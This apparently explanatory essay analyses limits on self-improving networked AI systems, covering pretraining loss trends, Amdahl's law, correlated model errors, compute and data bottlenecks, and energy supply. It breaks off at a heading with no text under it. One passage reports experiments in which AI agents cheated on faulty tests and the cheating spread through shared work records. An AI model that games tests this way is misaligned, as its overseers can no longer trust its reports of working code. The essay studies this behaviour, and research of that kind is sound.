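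Because AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others, the overall gain is smaller than the code figures suggest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The gain is smaller still if AI helps most with the parts that were already quick. Anthropic's figures measure how quickly people and AI do research now, so they could be accurate whether a ceiling is just ahead or there is none. Anthropic describes a future in which its exponential trends turn out to be S-curves. It considers this unlikely because none of the curves has started to flatten, but an S-curve can look exponential until quite late.

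In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that this stage produces. The post gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models, which measures the results of research rather than its speed. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

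*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

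This could be the start of AI speeding up its own development, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The model it finished around March 2026 then combined two years of research, most of it by people, and later models could use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The older figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but accepts is possible. OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

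Raschka points out that the chart also omits how much compute each model used. A lower loss could come from better software, more compute, or both, so the curve does not determine r. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He cautions that loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which rewards for success teach models to solve problems and act as assistants.

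Loss cannot fall below zero, and in practice its floor is higher, because nobody can predict every variable name a programmer will choose. The recent fall must therefore end, however intelligent the models become. A model at the floor would predict that sample of code as well as possible, but it could still have a great deal to learn about anything else.

Progress on broader measures of capability also sped up, but the pattern does not look much like self-improvement. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed none. The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the trends by company and found that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company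 had one speed-up, with steady progress before and after it. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so both may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning.

If r were well above 1 and AI were doing most of the research, progress should keep accelerating rather than speed up just once, but the acceleration might be hard to see at first. In Forethought's model, even with r at 2.5, software has to double between five and six times before the pace of progress doubles. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. At that rate, the first doubling of the pace would take more than a year, and a single large change in training methods could easily hide it.

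## What linking many AI systems adds and what it costs

The research model treats a thousand AI researchers as one quantity of effort, with a single exponent, λ, for duplicated work. Webminds on a network can also copy one another's skills, split up a job and check one another's answers, but they have to exchange messages and may all make the same mistakes. The no-ceiling argument assumes only that webminds on a network share what each gains. Some writers go further and argue that a closely connected group can become a mind in its own right.

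### From many minds to one

In *The Metasystem Transition*, the cyberneticists Turchin and Joslyn (1993) use that term for joining many copies of a system into a larger system and adding a mechanism that controls them. Their classic example is the first many-celled organisms. At first, control was little more than whatever held the cells together. Later the cells specialised into tissues and organs, with nerves and hormones controlling the whole. The controllers are often modified members of the group. Nerve cells, for example, are specialised cells, and officers are specialised soldiers (Turchin, 1991). According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, control always changes the parts in ways that make the whole perform better.

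Turchin and Joslyn describe human thinking as the control of association, and culture as the control of thinking. This sequence has no obvious last step if people can always copy and join systems again. But by their definition, each step requires only a new level of control, not greater intelligence, so an endless sequence would not show that a network's intelligence has no ceiling. An army of conscripts meets the definition and can do many things that one soldier can't, but it is not necessarily better at mathematics than its best mathematician.

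Francis Heylighen, another cyberneticist, applied the idea to the whole planet. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* describes the "global brain" as the network of all people, their computers and the links between them, which solves problems and discovers ideas with nobody in charge. Heylighen and a colleague proposed a way to make the Web learn. Whenever someone visited two pages within a short time, the Web would strengthen the link between them or create one, much as connections strengthen between brain cells that fire in close succession. Links that few people used would disappear. This would help people find related pages, but it falls far short of the planetary intelligence that the FAQ predicts.

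Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen in 1996, wanted a closer union. His *Mindplexes* (2003) defines a "mindplex" as a group of minds that each have their own consciousness and control, while the group also has a powerful consciousness and control. Neither level would dominate, whereas in a healthy person the whole mind dominates its parts, and in a society the individuals dominate the group. Goertzel expected AI systems to form a mindplex more easily than people, because they could communicate more richly. He planned to test this with Novamente, the successor to Webmind, but his team had written only about a quarter of its design at the time.

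Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). His definition doesn't require a shared consciousness. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that such a system can improve by adding members or organising them better, and that it does best on tasks that can be split into parts.

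Companies already work this way to some extent. *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could play great chess at one second per move. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible that large groups are weak at work that depends on one exceptional idea.

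### What a network gains

Copying is webminds' clearest advantage over people. A surgeon's skill takes years to pass on, whereas a webmind could send a new procedure to a thousand others in minutes. If each found a different improvement, and the improvements were compatible, every member could soon have all of them. But copying one member's skill can only raise the others to that member's level, so further progress still depends on new discoveries.

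Division of labour lets each member of a network become good at one part of a job. Parallel search raises the chance that at least one member finds what they are all looking for, just as repeated attempts do for a single model. Extra reviewers similarly reduce the number of errors that get through. If one reviewer misses 10% of the faults in a program, adding a second, independent reviewer who also misses 10% cuts the share missed by both to 1%. The gains from searching and reviewing depend on the attempts or reviewers being independent, which is often not the case for AI systems.

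### Work that has to happen in order

Adding AI systems to a network cannot speed up steps that must be done in sequence. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that most of this had to be done in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. He concluded that a machine could run only five to seven times as fast, however many processors it had.

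His paper contains no equation. The usual statement of Amdahl's law appears in a reply by Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and N is the number of processors or agents. If s is 5% and there are 100 agents, the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or 16.8.

| Agents | Speed-up if 5% is sequential | Speed-up if 1% is sequential |
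|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 |

Gustafson objected that this assumes a job of fixed size. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential share was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which the formula predicts speed-ups of about 110 to 200. The team measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they had made the simulations larger to suit the machine. Steps such as loading the program took about as long as before, while the parallel work grew with the number of processors. By this method, if 100 agents spend 5% of their time on sequential work, one agent would need 95 times as long to do the same enlarged job.

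Both calculations are correct, and both apply to self-rewriting. A larger network can test more ideas in each round, as Gustafson's larger simulations used more processors. But the network must finish building and testing one version before it can start on a version that builds on the results. If a round takes one webmind 100 days, and five of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence, no network can complete more than 73 rounds a year. This limits how many rounds the network can complete each year but doesn't determine how many it could eventually complete.

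### The cost of talking

Amdahl's formula leaves out messages between team members, which can make a larger team slower. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how many turns of reasoning and response AI agents needed. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, while a team with both a coordinator and direct contact between members averaged 44.3. Their fitted curve implies that doubling a team's size more than triples the number of turns. It predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, although they fitted it mainly to teams of three or four.

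*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of agents that built web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the amount per agent and the total rose.

A network can send fewer messages by limiting which agents talk to each other. If each of 256 agents has six neighbours, there are 768 links instead of the 32,640 needed to link every pair. Information then has to pass through several agents to cross the network, and somebody has to decide what is worth passing on.

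Attention is also limited. If each webmind can read 1,000 reports a year and writes one, it can follow all the work in a network of a thousand members, but only a thousandth of the work in a network of a million. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thinks human science already suffers from this. Using four lists of important advances, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell at least 1,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. Others replied that the easy discoveries were gone, and that people judge an advance's importance relative to its time. The second reply seriously weakens the argument, because a list of the top few discoveries of each period will show no growth even if science is producing far more.

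### Mistakes in common

Suppose n webminds estimate the same quantity. Each has errors with variance σ², the average squared error, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ (rho). We can then split each error into a part that all the webminds share, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses such a split to model when language models answer wrongly. Averaging the estimates leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

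variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the webminds' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten estimates leaves 37% of the error variance of a single estimate, and averaging 100 leaves 30.7%. Adding more webminds can never remove more than 70% of the variance. Because the typical error is the square root of the variance, it never falls below about 55% of a single webmind's.

Copies of one model tend to make the same errors because they have the same weights and learned from the same data. If they also make no random choices, their errors have a correlation of 1, and a million copies all give the same answer. Randomness makes their answers vary, but it doesn't add knowledge that the model lacks. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging the answers of even unlimited copies removes only a tenth of the variance.

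Different models do better than copies, but by less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Rearranging the variance formula shows that a panel of n judges with average error correlation ρ is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, or about 2.2 here. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

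The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. A webmind that took unanimous approval from its network as proof that a rewrite was safe would therefore be overconfident.

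Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Copying code within a network could also make errors more correlated. If every webmind adopts the best member's code, the average member improves, but the members become more alike and less useful as checks on one another.

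### When somebody in the group is right

A group of models often produces the right answer but fails to select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

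*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an exact upper limit on the accuracy of systems that choose among several models' answers. Let β be the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that chooses one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by deciding which model to ask, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. All 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

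Getting close to that ceiling is difficult too. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four methods of predicting which model to ask. The best method closed 9% of the gap, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

A reliable test lets a network find a correct answer even when most of its members are wrong. If a thousand webminds attempt a proof and one succeeds, a proof checker can identify the correct proof however many of the others agree on a mistake. Networks should therefore gain most from parallel search in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers can be tested, and less where they have to judge answers by vote.

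Chen's ceiling also does not apply to systems that combine partial answers into a new one. One webmind might prove the first half of a theorem and another the second half, although neither could prove the whole. The ceiling holds only for a particular group of models and set of questions, so adding a model that solves one of the 17 problems raises the ceiling.

Adding different agents can therefore help more than adding identical ones. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on seven benchmarks and found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They also proved that a team's discussion can never provide more information about an answer than is needed to remove the initial uncertainty about it. This is hardly a limit on intelligence, since it means only that a team cannot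 become more than certain of the answer to a given question.

Variety is hard to maintain as a group of agents grows. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many effectively different ideas groups of agents produced. The number per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, for totals of about 3.1 and 3.3. The four extra agents added almost no new ideas.

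### Teams against single agents

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison of AI teams and single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Besides a single agent, they tried four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose results a final step simply put together
- agents working under a coordinator
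- agents debating as equals
- a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct discussion

Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
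| Fixing real software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of agents performed between 81% better and 70% worse than a single agent, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. Financial analysis was easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger while another studied company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team had separate agents research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, and it used much of its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

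Teams that checked their work, either through members reviewing one another or through a coordinator, made 23% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose members worked independently made about 5% more. Teams also tended to add less when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. Mixing different models did not reliably help in a small trial on web research. Mixed teams under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and mixed teams whose members worked as equals scored only 2 points above them.

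Applying these results to a network of webminds requires some care. The two benchmarks for software and command-line work used only 20 tasks per combination, so the small differences may be due to chance. The models date from 2025, and no team had more than nine agents. Most importantly, the tests used a fixed budget, so they measure how much is lost by dividing a given amount of thinking, whereas each webmind joining a real network could bring its own computer. A team that is inefficient per unit of computing can still do more in total than any of its members.

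### When the network spreads a fault

A network that copies useful methods can also copy bad ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete honestly. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

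When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left it visible in the record, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. Vaid then placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%.

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted, and no agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Every task contained a fault that made cheating possible, so the percentages do not predict how often it would happen in ordinary work. But the experiments show that sharing can make a group less reliable than its members are alone. Goertzel worried that webminds would copy a selfish neighbour because selfishness was rewarded. In these experiments, the cheat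 spread among programs that had been following the rules, partly because it had passed a flawed test.

When networked systems rewrite their own programs, a change mistaken for an improvement could reach every member before anyone detects the error. To guard against this, the network could keep some members isolated, release new code to a few at a time and store old versions. All of these precautions slow the sharing that makes the network useful.

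### Whether a network has a higher ceiling

In principle, one computer with enough memory could run every webmind on a network in turn and pass their messages between them. It would be far slower but would reach the same answers to any problem that did not depend on timing. Linking webminds therefore cannot raise the upper limit on intelligence above what a single system could reach with enough time and the same programs, memory and information. The network adds speed and, in practice, much more memory and computing power than any one machine has.

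A network's ceiling doesn't have to be lower than that of its best member. If discussion does more harm than good, the other members can let the best one work alone, as long as they can tell which one it is.

A network can finish a given job only so quickly, because some steps must be done in order and its members must exchange messages. Errors that members share limit how reliable their joint judgments can be, and faults that spread between members can make those judgments worse than a single member's. Only Chen's bound limits the level of intelligence a network can reach, and it applies to a network whose members never change and that can only choose among their answers. A network that just adds copies of the same webmind will soon stop improving on questions where it has no reliable way to test answers.

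To go further, the network has to produce members that succeed where all the existing ones fail. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that it could, because collective, fast and qualitatively better minds could each eventually create the others and so indirectly do the same things. Ten thousand average physicists might never discover relativity, but they might build a machine that could. None of the drawbacks of networking rules this out, but, as in Good's argument, the group can find a better design only if one exists.

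## Compute, experiments and data as limits on self-improvement

A network of webminds could propose thousands of changes to its own training method in an hour, but it can rarely tell which ones work by reasoning alone. It has to train models with each change and compare the results, which takes computers and time. Some knowledge, such as how patients respond to a new drug, comes only from the outside world. Even a webmind that writes better and better code may therefore have to wait for experiments, data or chips.

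AI could make research labour very plentiful. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. An AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. The AI researchers would still have to share the same machines for their experiments.

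### Trading thinking for compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output per unit of time, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the thinking done by AI. The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute counts relative to thinking. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. It is unrelated to the earlier ρ, which stood for the correlation between errors.

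If α is 0.5 and ρ is −1, the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). With K and L both at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As L grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and output approaches 2, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute could at most double its output, no matter how many brilliant researchers it added.

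The cap depends heavily on ρ. The table keeps K at 1 and α at 0.5.

| ρ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 10,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 100 | no cap |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2,550 | no cap |

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no cap. It also has no cap for any ρ above 0.

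Any cap limits the rate of research, because Y measures how much research gets done in a year, not the total accumulated. In the research model, a constant research effort still raises software efficiency forever. If unlimited thinking doubled that effort and λ were 0.6, a webmind would reach each level of software efficiency in about two thirds of the time, but the slower process would eventually reach the same levels. The cap rules out lasting acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as research advances. Even if r is above 1, progress can speed up only while more thinking still raises output.

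### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips. If compute can easily replace people, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to chip rental prices.

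They express the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 therefore means a ρ above 0 and no cap. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee.

They then counted only near-frontier experiments, meaning runs as large as the company's main training runs, that its research compute could support. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

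The results conflict because compute became much cheaper while training runs grew even faster. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the companies' spending on compute rose relative to their spending on wages. If research needs raw compute, they were spending relatively more on something that had become cheaper, so compute probably replaces people well. If research needs full-size experiments, they were spending relatively more on something whose price had risen faster than wages, presumably because they could not do without it.

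The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result. The ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error would not affect the results, because the method relies on changes over time, but the true ratio may well have changed.

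The raw-compute result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough for a cap to exist. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether smarter researchers need fewer experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that any cap is probably high. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, so applying them to a 10,000-fold increase in thinking is a very long extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter. A smarter AI researcher can choose more informative experiments,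 stop failing experiments early and test ideas on smaller models. Forethought puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0.

History gives this view some support. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell sharply, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against the extreme result that thinking is worthless without more full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence about a webmind with fixed hardware, because the compute available for small experiments grew throughout those years.

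Smaller experiments also raise the cap without necessarily removing it. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can do 1,000 times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed saving does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To escape the cap, webminds would have to keep learning from runs that are ever smaller relative to the largest one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at increasingly large scales.

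Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Magic, a company without a giant stock of chips, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that better methods let it match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model that anyone can download, with about 50 times less computation, at a cost of about $0.5 million. It then used ten times that amount of computation and beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. Scarce compute evidently did not prevent a very large gain in efficiency. However, the result does not show how many experiments it took to find those methods, and ρ depends on that number.

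METR's tests of AI agents are less encouraging about what abundant thinking can achieve. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, with budgets that covered both their own running costs and their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each further 1%. Since the agents could have spent more on experiments, they probably lacked good ideas rather than compute.

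Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that, with human labour and training compute held constant, progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research about 15% more productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came after models had advanced by about 16 points, which is no more than about 9% per point. The return per point seems to be rising, however, so this rough calculation is a better guide to the recent past than to the next few years.

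Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which allows at most four generations a year if each must build on the last. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### When fixed compute caps the level

A shortage of compute could do more than slow research. Some methods pay off only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains over older designs at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula:

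C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of the model, A is the quality of its algorithms, T is the compute used to train it, and min means the smaller of the two numbers. With T at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If T doubles to 20, the maximum rises to 400.

In this model, a webmind confined to the same machines has a ceiling on its level of intelligence, however long it thinks. But Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the model. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept buying more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Such a search could be expected to produce a result like Magic's, but that result does not show that the search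 could go on forever.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's bottlenecks

Ten years after Webmind Inc. closed, Goertzel addressed these obstacles in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011), which answers each item on Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. Loosemore and Goertzel assumed that someone had already built an AI able to understand its own design, and argued that it would probably reach 100 to 1,000 times the human level. They thought nobody could yet say anything sensible about million-fold increases, so they did not defend the claim that intelligence has no upper limit.

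Their most accurate prediction so far is that a convincing prototype would attract so much investment that the general state of the economy would hardly matter. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are now spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They were also right to dismiss the idea that human-level thought might need quantum computers, at least for mathematics and programming, where AI now does expert work on ordinary chips.

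They argued that an AI could understand its own code at least as well as people do, and that if the code proved too complex, it could build faster hardware instead. The first claim looks sound now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies. But turning to hardware replaces one bottleneck with another, since faster hardware requires new chips and factories.

Some forecasters expected the first self-improving AI to need either a supercomputer, which would allow few copies and a slow start, or modest machines, which would allow many copies and a fast start. The result was a mixture of the two, because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, but running each copy takes so little that one company could run millions. An improvement that requires retraining is therefore still slow to make, even though the network can copy the finished model quickly.

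Loosemore and Goertzel also doubted that AIs would often have to wait for messages from one another, because research divides into many separate parts. Some research does, but teams of AI agents have since wasted much of their effort on messages when a task did not divide well. Loosemore and Goertzel expected the speed of light to leave room for a thousandfold speed-up, because signals travel much more slowly in the brain than in electronics. This argument is reasonable for speed-ups in that range, but it doesn't extend to unlimited speed.

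Their answer about slow experiments has held up worst. They argued that laboratories were short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had also reached the limit on how fast anyone can do experiments. Companies, they said, complained about the cost of staff and did "not complain that nature is just too slow". In AI research, experiments now use most of the compute at a company like OpenAI, and chips are a major expense.

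The argument also has a gap, because experiments could become the limit without any coincidence. Once AI makes scientists plentiful, the next constraint limits progress, at whatever speed it sets in. With ρ at −0.2, research on fixed hardware could become at most 32 times as fast, far short of a thousandfold. Loosemore and Goertzel could reply that clever scientists would invent quicker experiments, which is surely true to some extent, but they had no way to estimate how much quicker.

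### Data from people, from programs and from the world

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the amount of such text is limited. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

In some fields, programs can make their own data. AlphaGo Zero could learn from games against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. In mathematics, a model can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones a proof checker accepts. In programming, it can run its code against tests, although tests can miss errors. Biology has no such instant check, so progress there may have to rely on feedback from real experiments, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

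Self-improvement could be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. A webmind could improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at medicine or management. Such a system would fall well short of what Goertzel meant by achieving complex goals in complex environments.

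In a 2026 article, Forethought argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Today's best training data comes from human experts and from software that people built, and an AI that surpasses both will have to produce better data itself. AI will also have to learn new methods without the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that taught it the old ones. Forethought expects these handicaps to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If two steps would have taken four months and one month, a 50% delay makes them six months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast.

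The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap stays constant. If the second step took six times as long as it would have without the shortage, it too would last six months, and there would be no acceleration. An AI may well find it harder to produce useful training data the further it gets from what people can demonstrate or check.

Forethought's best reply is that AI could invent a way of learning that needs far less data. Language models are trained on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, so the human brain is proof that much more efficient learning is possible. Such a method would probably work in many fields, since the same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Collecting data on real jobs could then be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded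 their screens for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience.

That would work for skills that people already practise, but some facts take time to appear. A thousand patients who take a drug for four months also add up to more than 300 years of use, but none of them would show a side effect that takes 20 years to develop. Anthropic likewise says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". A webmind might predict the side effect from its knowledge of biology, and a good enough prediction would save many lives, but it would still have to wait to find out whether it was right. Running many trials at once would answer more questions per decade without answering any one of them sooner.

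### Chips and electricity

The cap in the production function applies to a fixed amount of compute, and it rises in proportion to K. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cap of 2 in the example with ρ at −1 would become about 72 after three years. Anthropic expects that if AI took over its own development entirely, the pace would depend on how much compute was available and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. It also warns that the real constraint could be how fast people can make chips and expand the electricity grid.

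In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The agency says growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can now supply, and some will never be built. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

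These figures are hard to reconcile with the recent growth in compute. Five more years at 3.3-fold a year would multiply AI computing capacity by almost 400, while the electricity for all data centres only doubles. AI can take a larger share of that electricity, and newer chips do more calculations with the same energy, but together these would have to make up a difference of almost 200-fold, so the growth in compute seems more likely to slow.

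More capable AI could ease the shortage. It could design better chips, earn money to buy more machines and eventually run robots that build factories. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic feedback loops in their model but expect them to be slower than the software loop, because every round involves construction and manufacturing. A webmind network waiting for a grid connection or memory chips has hit a rate ceiling, and its progress can speed up again when the new machines start running.

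## Limits from logic, computability and information

Some proposed limits on the intelligence of networked AI systems that rewrite their own programs would apply even with unlimited chips and electricity. They rest on theorems about what a program can prove, how much information it can contain and what it can compute. The theorems are sound, but none of them is about intelligence, so deriving an upper limit on intelligence from them takes a further inference, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

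### The Gödel machine

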